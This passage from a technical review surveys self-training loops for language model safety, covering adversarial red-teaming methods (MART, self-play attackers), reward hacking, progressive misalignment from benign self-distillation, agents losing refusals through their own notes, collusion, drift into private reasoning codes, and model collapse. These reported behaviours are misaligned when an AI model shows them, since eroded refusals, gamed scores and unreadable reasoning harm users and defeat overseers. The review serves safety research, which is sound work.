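Repeating the rounds of search and training has a much larger effect. Three rounds gave a score of 0.880, compared with 0.734 when the data for all the prompts was generated in a single round. Training three times as long on the first round's data gave 0.675, slightly worse than training on it once, because the model handled jailbreaks less well even though it refused more of the plain unsafe requests. The gain from repeated rounds fits the earlier calculation for best-of-N, where each round multiplies the effect of the last because the search draws on a better model.

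The jailbreak prompts were added only after the first round, which makes the trend across rounds harder to interpret. Llama gained 0.04 in the first round, then 0.10 and 0.08 in the next two. The later gains could reflect training on prompts that resemble the test. But the single-round version used all the prompts, apparently including the jailbreaks, and still fell well short of the three-round result, so the prompts alone can't explain it. They may have helped most once the model could handle some of them, since a search can't select a safe response if every path leads to compliance. Running three rounds without jailbreaks would show how much of the gain depends on them.

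### Models that score their own answers

STAIR took its scoring method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). They wanted to avoid a fixed reward model, which can't improve along with the model it trains. In each round, the model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores them from 0 to 5 using written criteria. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model writes and scores the next batch.

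"Self-Rewarding Language Models" started with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. The paper counts this fine-tuned model as the first of three iterations, so the loop ran twice.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (human data) | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
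| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became a slightly better judge without training on any new scoring examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scoring improves as the model gets better at following instructions, because scoring is itself an instruction-following task. Most of the model's ability as a judge still came from the human data. A version trained without the scoring examples agreed with people only 65.1 percent of the time. Those examples added more than 13 points, and the two rounds added 3. The wording of the scoring instructions had an even larger effect, since using a different five-point scale reduced agreement to 26.6 percent for the version without scoring examples.

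The loop also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, to compare answers from successive stages of training and decide when to stop. The answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the win rates. In a small blind test, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. As in STAIR, training on preference pairs improved the model, but adding only high-scoring answers didn't.

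Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation to future work. They suggested that a model could catch harder safety problems in later rounds as its judging improved. But their scoring criteria were relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, so a clear, expert answer to a harmful request could earn all five points.

Zhang and colleagues tested the safety of self-rewarding as a baseline for STAIR, using three rounds and the same prompts. Llama refused 99 percent of the plain unsafe requests in XSTest, up from 88 percent, but its StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.405 to 0.463. Qwen's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.381 to 0.506. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loop strengthened the models' tendency to refuse obviously unsafe requests without teaching them to analyze disguised ones. The self-rewarding baseline used neither tree search nor GPT-4o's reasoning examples, so the comparison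 doesn't isolate the benefit of the search. Both STAIR models had already scored well above the baseline on StrongREJECT after the warm-up alone.

### Attackers that learn along with the model

A loop with a fixed set of prompts runs out of failures to learn from as the model improves. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which predates both of these methods, addresses this by training an attacker as well. The attacker and the target both start from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. In each round, the attacker writes new prompts modeled on its earlier successes, and the target answers them. Two reward models rate the answers for safety and helpfulness. Prompts that draw an unsafe answer become training data for the attacker, and answers that score well on both measures become training data for the target.

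The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model rated as violations. The researchers wrote both SafeEval and the attacker's seed prompts, but the Anthropic prompts come from an outside collection.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
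| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the second round, the attacker succeeded slightly more often even though the target had become safer on both fixed tests, so the attacker was learning too. It then fell behind, and by the fourth round only about a tenth of its prompts worked. That left too few failures to train on, and Ge and colleagues stopped. They suggest that going further would require other kinds of attack or human testers.

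The safety reward model both selected the training data and graded these results. Violations on SafeEval fell by 84.7 percent by its ratings and by about 54 percent by human ratings, from 17.2 to 8.0 percent of answers. The gap may mean that the model learned to raise its reward score in ways that people didn't value. But people also found about twice as many violations as the reward model did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which weren't trained with MART. The reward model seems to miss violations in general when they are rare, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the model learned to game it.

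MART's target model learned only by imitating good answers, a method that failed in STAIR's one-round test. Unlike STAIR, MART started with a model that had almost no safety training, so the model could learn a lot even from crude examples. MART also used context distillation in the first round to get enough good answers, and drew several answers per prompt in the last round. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4 percent between the first and last rounds on one test and hardly changed on another. *MTSA* (2025) extended this kind of loop to multi-turn conversations and used MART as a baseline.

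*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender. The method, SELF-REDTEAM, uses reinforcement learning to update the model continuously as it plays both roles, rather than in separate rounds. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model reasons before it acts, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

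The WildGuard classifier determines whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. If both parts of the reward have a weight of 1, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request and loses 2 for helping with it. It earns 2 for answering a harmless request properly and nothing for refusing it. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it also benefits from provoking unnecessary refusals, and a defender that refuses everything does badly.

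Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is rated at least zero. The proof assumes that refusing always earns exactly zero. If any prompt got an answer with a negative rating, the attacker would concentrate on the prompts with the worst ratings, and the defender could do better by refusing them, so the players wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

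The theorem doesn't show that training reaches such an equilibrium, and the game used in training adds rewards for format and for preserving the original request's purpose. The guarantee also covers only what the reward model rates as safe, so an unsafe answer that the model wrongly rates as safe still satisfies the theorem.

The main practical question is whether a changing attacker does better than a fixed set of attacks. The first three columns give attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B, the fourth gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless prompts it answered, and the last gives its win rate against a GPT-4 model on everyday instructions. The chat data are harmless examples that the original model answered.

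| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks and chat data | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play alone | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play and chat data | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model safer than training on fixed attacks did, but led to slightly more refusals. Self-play without the chat data made the model safer still, but its everyday answers became much worse. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly reached almost perfect scores on those attacks and then did worse on new ones, which supports the explanation that self-play helps because the attacker changes.

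The attacker benefits from a changing opponent too. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86 percent of its prompts, while under self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30 percent. Self-play took 44 to 48 percent more time than training on fixed attacks, not counting the chat data.

The effect of removing hidden reasoning varied by model. Qwen2.5-14B still did well, and was safer on several tests than with the full method. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 53 percent of the harmless prompts, down from 94 percent with hidden reasoning.

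WildGuard supplied the reward and also graded some of the tests, so Liu and colleagues checked the results with other judges. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Qwen3Guard supplying the reward instead and kept the original grading. Eight of the eleven safety and compliance scores improved, one stayed the same, and only the two measures of harmless requests answered got slightly worse. If the earlier gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, changing the training judge should have made the scores worse.

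Separate judges scored the attacks that adapt to the model's answers. On Qwen2.5-14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent according to HarmBench's classifier. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, still succeeded 66 percent of the time according to GPT-4o, down from 76 percent.

Liu and colleagues also cite benchmarks with fixed labels, including StrongREJECT, and state that the method improved on all of them. But in their own results, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1 to 95.8 percent. Fixed labels specify which prompts a model should refuse, but each answer still has to be classified as a refusal or not. The checks make it unlikely that the gains come from exploiting one classifier, but they can't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

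### Why a model can improve by its own judgment

A model that trains on its own output gets no new facts from outside, so it may seem strange that it can improve. The usual explanation is that judging an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a measurement. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of a model's answers, and let $\pi^w$ be the distribution left after the model has filtered or reweighted its answers by its own scores. The generation-verification gap is

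$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J(\pi^w) - J(\pi)$$

If training reproduces the filtered distribution with a loss of quality of at most $\varepsilon$, the next model $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \text{gap}(\pi) - \varepsilon$$

In the first example of the false accusation, search reduced harm by 43.75 points (the gap) and distillation lost 8.75 of those points ($\varepsilon$), which left an improvement of 35.

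Under the formula, a model can improve itself only if its answers vary in quality, its scores correlate with true quality, and training preserves most of the gain from selecting high-scoring answers. The second condition is the hardest to check in safety work, because checking it requires a better judge than the model itself.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics, where they could check the answers. With nearly all the scoring methods, small models such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen models had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did better when they reasoned before scoring. With some scoring methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with training compute. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the judge's strength and shrank with the generator's.

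The gap, or how much filtering improves the average answer, shrank to about zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the size of the model. This can happen because few bad answers remain or because the model can't tell which ones are bad, and the gap alone isn't enough to determine which. STAIR hadn't clearly reached this point after three rounds, but it added new prompts along the way.

There is some reason to expect a positive gap in safety. Earlier experiments found that a model's internal state often distinguishes harmful from harmless answers while the model is complying. STAIR's models also had an advantage as judges, because they rated finished answers and reasoned before rating them. But disguised harmful answers are harder to recognize than plainly harmful ones, so the gap may be smallest on the prompts that matter most.

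Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study what a self-training loop can learn and how much data it needs. They call the process sharpening because it concentrates the model's probability on answers the model already scores highly. For their proofs, they use a simple score, the log-probability that the starting model assigns to the whole answer. A model is sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives the starting model's most likely answer almost every time.

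The likeliest answer may be one that the model rarely produces. A long answer can be likelier than any other and still have a tiny probability, and choosing the likeliest token at each position doesn't always find it. Best-of-N can find it by drawing many answers and keeping the likeliest. How many draws this takes depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

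where $y^*(x)$ is the likeliest answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 1/2 on half the prompts and 1/1,000 on the rest, $C$ is 501, so the difficult prompts determine almost all of the cost. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on best-of-N answers reaches a sharpened model with a number of samples proportional to $C$, and that in the worst case no method limited to sampling and scoring can do much better. They also show that reinforcement learning that deliberately explores new answers can avoid this dependence for some classes of model.

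The proof for fine-tuning assumes that the student can represent the best-of-N distribution exactly. Huang and colleagues consider this more plausible for best-of-N, which runs many short computations in parallel, than for a long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. STAIR's students still write out their reasoning, so they don't have to compress it.

In their experiments, fine-tuning on the most likely of 50 answers improved a small Microsoft model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 19 percent, compared with the original model choosing the most likely token each time. The improvement was 12 percent on logic puzzles but only 2 percent on school mathematics. These figures come from the best stage of each training run. In some tests of the search itself, drawing more answers lowered accuracy because the search favored shorter answers, which tend to be more likely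 but left out useful reasoning.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to repeated rounds. In their version, the model in round $t$ scores answers by its own current log-probability, trains on comparisons between them, and uses its updated probabilities in the next round. They measure progress with the same kind of coefficient, calculated for the current model:

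$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

It falls toward 1 as the model becomes more certain of its likeliest answer. Their main result is that a poor start matters less with every round:

$$\kappa_T \le U + q^T(\kappa_0 - U), \qquad q \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{nc}}$$

Here $U$ is a fixed level that doesn't depend on the starting model, $n$ is the number of comparisons per round, and $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence assigns to its most likely answer, across all prompts. Because $q$ is less than 1, the update is a contraction, meaning that the influence of $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially. By contrast, Fu and colleagues prove that after a single round, a model with a large $\kappa_0$ can fail whatever the training method, unless it has enough data.

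The assumptions weaken this explanation considerably. The model class must contain the ideal result of each update, and the likeliest answer must stay ahead of its closest rival by a fixed margin. The confidence $c$ must also stay above zero throughout, including in the starting model. With $c$ defined this way, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Fu and colleagues' final limit on the failure rate is proportional to

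$$\frac{1}{\sqrt c} + \frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}$$

Only the second term shrinks with more rounds, and it is never larger than the first, so extra rounds can reduce the whole limit by at most half. For long answers, $c$ is also extremely small. If the most likely answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 38,000.

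Fu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident in its own most likely answer. They describe this as a guarantee for alignment, but the theorem doesn't require that answer to be safe. In the four-answer version of the letter example, the complete letter is the most likely answer at 40 percent, although half of all answers are refusals. If the reward and the KL penalty have equal weight, an exact update squares every probability and rescales. Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers rises from 50 percent to 57, then 73, then 91 percent. Meanwhile, $\kappa$ for this prompt falls from 2.5 to 1.1, which is steady progress by the theorem's measure.

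STAIR's models instead judge whether an answer is safe, so they can score a refusal above a harmful answer even when the harmful answer is more likely. This is why STAIR's loop can improve safety, but the contraction theorem doesn't cover this kind of judge.

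## Drift and collapse over repeated rounds

A model can become less safe over repeated rounds because its behavior drifts or its answers become much less varied. This can happen even if the scorer never overrates an answer, and even if the loop has no scorer.

Let $\pi_k$ be the model after $k$ rounds, and $\mathbb{E}_k[z]$ the share of its answers that have some trait, such as helping with a harmful request. The change over $K$ rounds is the sum of the changes in each round:

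$$\mathbb{E}_K[z]-\mathbb{E}_0[z]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mathbb{E}_k[z]-\mathbb{E}_{k-1}[z]\big)$$

Drift is a change in a model's trait that builds up over repeated rounds although nobody selected for it. Its size depends mostly on whether the rounds move the trait in the same direction. If each round moves the trait by one percentage point, after 25 rounds the model will typically be about 5 points from its starting value if the directions are random, and 25 points away if they are all the same.

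Collapse is a loss of variety over the rounds that ends in repetitive or meaningless text. One measure of variety is the entropy $H(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$. The quantity $e^{H}$ is the effective number of different answers, which equals $n$ if the model gives $n$ answers equally often. In the four-answer letter example, this number is 3.6 for the starting model and 1.1 for best-of-16. Some of that loss is intended, because the search is meant to remove the letters, but over many rounds the same narrowing can also remove answers that users need.

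In reward hacking, by contrast, the model learns to give bad answers that score well, which can only happen if the scorer makes mistakes.

### Progressive misalignment

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) produced drift without a scorer, an attacker or any initial harmful answers. They used two open 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and Qwen3 14B, and 20 harmful prompts, such as a question about tricking people into revealing their passwords. Both models initially refused these prompts or answered them safely.

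The training was a form of context distillation in which the model is its own teacher. At each step, the model receives one of the prompts with a short cue, such as "Excellent", and writes an answer $y$. Training then moves its token probabilities without the cue toward its probabilities with the cue:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

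Here $f$ is the cue and $\bar\theta$ is the model's current weights, which the update treats as fixed. The updated model is both teacher and student for the next prompt, so each update is a separate round. OPSA, the self-distillation method described earlier, also trains a model to match itself under an instruction, but its teacher is always the starting model.

The starting models didn't become more willing to help with harmful requests when the prompt included the cue "Excellent", which is vague praise, or "I like Owls", which has nothing to do with the requests. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

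After training with "Excellent", Phi-4 complied with 94 percent of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 26 percent, and Qwen3 14B complied with 97 percent, up from 31 percent. Phi-4 needed only four passes through the 20 training prompts, or about 80 updates. None of those prompts appear in the benchmark. After training with "I like Owls", Phi-4 complied with 89 percent. The control cue left both models about as safe as before or safer.

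Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an on-policy version. The student writes its answer without the cue, and the teacher then computes its token probabilities with the cue added as feedback on that answer. Compliance rose to between 47 and 57 percent with "Excellent", and to 73 percent for Qwen3 14B with "I like Owls". These runs used lower learning rates and took 20 to 50 passes through the prompts, compared with three to six for the off-policy runs. Training on the student's own text didn't prevent the drift, but it seems to have made it slower and usually smaller.

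The models' scores on school mathematics and instruction following didn't fall, so a developer who tested only general abilities after each round would not have noticed a problem.

In a more realistic test, Qwen3 8B responded to Qwen3 14B's answers while playing one of two users, an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical usefulness. Both users were told to accept refusals, and after the first refusals they praised the model for being clear and firm. Compliance still rose from 31 percent to as much as 55 percent on-policy. It reached 64 percent in the off-policy version, where the user states a preference before the model answers.

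These users were less neutral than the fixed cues. They had to be positive about whatever the model wrote, so they also praised harmful answers once those appeared. In the off-policy version, they asked for clear and useful explanations, which a refusal doesn't provide.

### Small shifts that compound

The drift depends on the teacher changing along with the student. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the starting models on the first teacher's safe answers, compliance fell slightly. When they kept the off-policy loss but froze the teacher at its original weights, compliance didn't rise either. So the early training answers did not cause the drift on their own.

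The proposed explanation is that the cue slightly changes how the model is likely to begin its answer. Training builds that change into the model, and the cue then shifts the new model a little further. The measurements fit this explanation. The trained model moved steadily away from the original, and most of the difference was in the first few tokens, where the effects of safety training are often concentrated.

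Some invented numbers show how quickly this can grow. Suppose a model opens one answer in 1,000 with words that lead to compliance, and the cue multiplies the odds of such an opening by 1.1. If each update copies the teacher exactly, the odds after $k$ updates are

$$\text{odds}_k = 1.1^k\,\text{odds}_0$$

The probability is only 4 percent after 40 updates but 67 percent after 80. With a frozen teacher, the factor of 1.1 applies only once, and the probability stays at 0.11 percent however long training lasts. When the factor applies every round, repetition gradually reduces the influence of a good start, just as it reduces the influence of a poor one in the contraction theorem. A cue that favors refusal has a factor below 1, so repetition makes the model safer.

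Larger models drifted more. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the smallest became slightly safer, while the largest became 64 percentage points more compliant on SORRY-Bench. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so a cue shifts their probabilities further. The smaller models also started out more compliant, which left less room for an increase.

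The explanation is still a hypothesis. It doesn't predict which cues are dangerous, and it isn't obvious why owls would make a model more willing to help with crimes.

### Which prompts cause the drift

According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, preliminary runs on randomly generated harmless prompts didn't make the models less safe. They then looked for harmless prompts that would. For each candidate, they estimated how much one update would favor harmful answers over refusals:

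$$s = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}\right]$$

$\Delta\theta$ is the change in weights from an update on the harmless prompt. $J$ is an average over a separate set of harmful prompts. For each harmful prompt, $y^+$ is a harmful answer from an already misaligned model, $y^-$ is a safe answer from the original model, and $|y|$ is the answer's length. Updates on the harmless prompts with the highest scores should do the most damage.

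The table shows the percentage compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent". The mixed sets combine harmful prompts with unscored harmless ones.

| Model and training | Before | 25% harmless | 50% harmless | 75% harmless | Harmless only, highest scores | Harmless only, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, off-policy | 26 | 99 | 94 | 90 | 70 | 55 |
| Phi-4, on-policy | 26 | 79 | 98 | 75 | 70 | 47 |
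| Qwen3 14B, off-policy | 31 | 88 | 84 | 72 | 83 | 28 |
| Qwen3 14B, on-policy | 31 | 49 | 48 | 14 | 53 | 23 |

Mixing in harmless prompts prevented the rise in compliance in only one of the twelve runs, the on-policy Qwen run with 75 percent harmless prompts. Training only on the prompts with the lowest scores (last column) was safe for Qwen, as the researchers had hoped, but Phi-4's compliance about doubled. That makes it hard to rely on the preliminary finding that random harmless prompts do no damage, at least for Phi-4.

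The published figures are close to the worst outcome of each run. If a model trains this way for long enough, its answers degenerate, for example into repetitions of the cue. The researchers excluded any version with more than 5 percent degenerate answers and, from the rest, reported the one that scored as most misaligned on a separate set of test questions. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point might get a much less harmful model, or one that no longer worked.

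None of these runs filtered the training data, either. In a loop such as STAR-S, a classifier would discard harmful answers as soon as they appeared. But it would keep the early refusals, and the drift begins with small changes in those refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test whether removing the later, harmful answers would be enough to stop the drift.

### Loops that train only for skill

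Many self-training loops are not designed to improve safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines how such loops affect safety and calls the resulting damage misevolution. In one case, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks, solves them, and learns by reinforcement from whether the code runs correctly. The table compares four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training.

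| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Malicious code requests refused | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – | 17.5 → 25.3 |
| 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – | 21.7 → 35.2 |
| 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 19.9 → 31.7 |
| 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 31.4 → 39.0 |

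All four models became better at programming and less safe. Safety fell most on requests for malicious code, the test closest to what the models had been practicing. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training with two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, they found a gradual decline.

The tasks and solutions contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the models hadn't learned from bad examples. To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on all the correct solutions from the 7B Coder's run. The original model gave safe answers 70.5 percent of the time on HarmBench, compared with 63.5 percent for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 52.25 percent for the fine-tuned model.

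Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that optimization pressure is the main cause, but the comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that misevolution doesn't require the feedback loop behind progressive misalignment, where a fixed dataset did no harm. Imitating the solutions did more than twice as much damage as reinforcement learning, in a single round of training on a fixed dataset. Misevolution looks more like ordinary forgetting, which previous work has also found after fine-tuning on harmless data, and a self-training loop keeps adding to it.

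Preference training can reverse some of the damage. Training on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers raised the 7B Base model's HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. This requires outside data and someone to notice the problem, so the loop is no longer automatic.

Shao and colleagues found a similar decline in SEAgent, a model that learns to operate a computer by practicing tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 risky tasks, it carried out the unsafe action 39.5 percent of the time before this training and 55.3 percent after. For example, it initially refused to edit a frightening picture into an ordinary video to startle viewers on social media, but did so after training. It also fell for phishing websites much more often, although it became safer in tasks involving tests meant to block automated programs.

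### Changes without new weights

An agent can also change its behavior by reading a record of its own past actions. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model summarized what it had learned from three rounds of software repairs. With those notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent of malicious code requests, down from 99.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9 percent.

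Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied how such a record can override earlier training in *Alignment Tipping Process*. In their main experiment, a model solves mathematics problems either directly, with a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a programming tool, with a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The net reward for a correct answer to an easy problem is therefore 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it. On hard problems, using the tool often gives a higher net reward.

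The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then added results from easy problems to the prompt, one per round, and tested the models on hard problems.

| Model | Tool use, start | Tool use, round 5 | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
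| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Both trained models started out more accurate than the original model, but after five easy problems they were slightly less accurate than it. The weights hadn't changed, so removing the history from the prompt should restore the trained models' earlier behavior.

In a second experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them took part. With a threshold of four, 76.8 percent of the original agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1 percent after DPO and 35.7 percent after GRPO. With low thresholds, early success led more agents to collude in later rounds. When collusion required six or eight agents, early failures drove the rate down, often almost to zero. The same learning process can therefore strengthen or weaken a trained norm, depending on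 whether the agents see collusion succeed.

Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods give only limited protection, but their third experiment is more encouraging. In group negotiations, agents trained with DPO to hold their assigned positions rarely violated them throughout six rounds, while untrained agents violated theirs increasingly often.

In the tool and collusion tests, the environment rewarded the behavior the researchers counted as failure, so these results partly reflect bad incentives. They matter for distillation because developers often train on an agent's transcripts. If developers delete the history from the prompt and keep the actions, as in context distillation, they could make a temporary change permanent.

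### Drift in the language of reasoning

Repeated training can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask when this can happen. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards a model only for a correct final answer. They define language drift as the average divergence between human language and the model's output:

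$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer provably allows a model's reasoning to drift without limit. The model can replace every word of its reasoning with a private code and get the same reward, as long as its answer stays correct.

Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset allows only a limited amount. For one prompt, suppose the average loss never rises above its initial value $C$. If a text makes up a share $d$ of the training data, its contribution to the loss is $-d\ln\pi(y)$, which can't exceed $C$, so

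$$\pi(y)\ge e^{-C/d}$$

The model's probability for a text in its data can never fall to zero, but the lower limit may be very loose. With $C=2$ and $d=0.1$, the probability could fall to about two in a billion. The proof also assumes a fixed dataset. In repeated distillation, the model generates new data for each round, so the limit applies to each round separately and the total drift can keep growing.

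Sullivan and Koller tested three small models on school mathematics. They gave other models part of each model's reasoning, without the question, and measured how often they could guess the first model's eventual answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning learned through reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning learned through fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. Copies of the same model trained in separate reinforcement learning runs also became worse at following each other's reasoning, so each had drifted in its own direction.

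Qwen showed virtually no difference. It could already solve many of the problems before training, so reinforcement mostly taught it to stop after giving its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behavior. This evidence is early, since it comes from one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. If their conclusion holds, a loop that mostly makes existing refusals more frequent should cause little language drift, while one that teaches a model to reason about disguised requests could cause more.

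The paper also proves that limiting language drift limits the reward a model can reach. Its definition of drift covers final answers as well as reasoning, so the theorem doesn't show that better answers require less readable reasoning. For example, a model that reasons in perfect English and always gives the same correct answer has infinite drift by this measure if people sometimes answer differently.

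### How rare answers disappear

Collapse can result from chance alone. Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers to a disguised request point out the hidden danger. Developers draw 100 answers and train the next model to reproduce exactly the proportions in that sample. The chance that none of the 100 answers points out the danger is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the next model never points out the danger, and neither does any later model trained the same way.

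An answer that survives the first round can still disappear in a later one. The total chance that it has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds, 73 percent after five and 84 percent after ten. Its average share over many repetitions of the experiment stays at 1 percent, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives. No single round is biased against it, but the chance of loss grows because an answer that disappears can't come back, while one that has become more common can still disappear later.

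Shumailov and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2024 under the name model collapse. According to *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), they showed that indiscriminate training on a model's own output makes the rare parts of the original data vanish, both in language models and in other generative models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the damage can appear after only a few rounds, and sooner if the starting model is weak or a large share of each round's data is new synthetic text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) cites earlier work in which repeated self-training reduced the variety of words and sentence structures more than the variety of meanings.

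Search protects the rare answers that its scorer ranks highly and speeds up the loss of the rest. If the scorer ranks the answer that points out the danger first, best-of-4 raises its share from 1 to 3.9 percent, and the chance that it is missing from 100 selected answers falls from 37 to 1.8 percent. If the scorer ranks it last, perhaps because it is long, best-of-4 returns it once in 100 million searches, and it disappears almost at once.

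Ferbach and colleagues analyzed repeated training on selected outputs in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), they found that such training implicitly optimizes a fixed preference and risks amplifying bias, and that real data stabilize it. The later paper studies preferences that change in response to the model's output. It finds that these preferences can drift too, and that diversity may still collapse.

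An experiment in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the narrowing in image generation. The researchers repeatedly trained an image model on outputs selected to favor airplanes, and each round produced more airplanes. The selection worked as intended, but the model was supposed to draw ten kinds of object, so it also lost variety.

### Collapse in safety training

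Refusals are especially repetitive. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured this with self-BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a model's answers share. Answers to harmful requests overlapped much more than answers to normal ones. Both sets of requests came from the same distribution, so the repetition came from the refusals rather than the prompts.

The paper then compared training on one fixed refusal, on one fixed but unrelated sentence, and on natural safe answers written for each prompt. Training on the fixed refusal behaved like learning to give the same output whatever the request. The paper proposes that this makes such refusals easy to learn and easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite. This could help explain why practicing programming was enough to weaken refusal in Absolute Zero.

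A search that prefers safe answers can worsen collapse over several rounds. If the scorer gives every refusal nearly the same high score, the search doesn't favor refusals that explain the particular danger, and it tends to select the most common wording. The attack success rate could keep falling while the model learns less and less about why a request is harmful. Developers can check for this after each round by measuring how varied the model's responses are, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

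### Keeping old data in the loop

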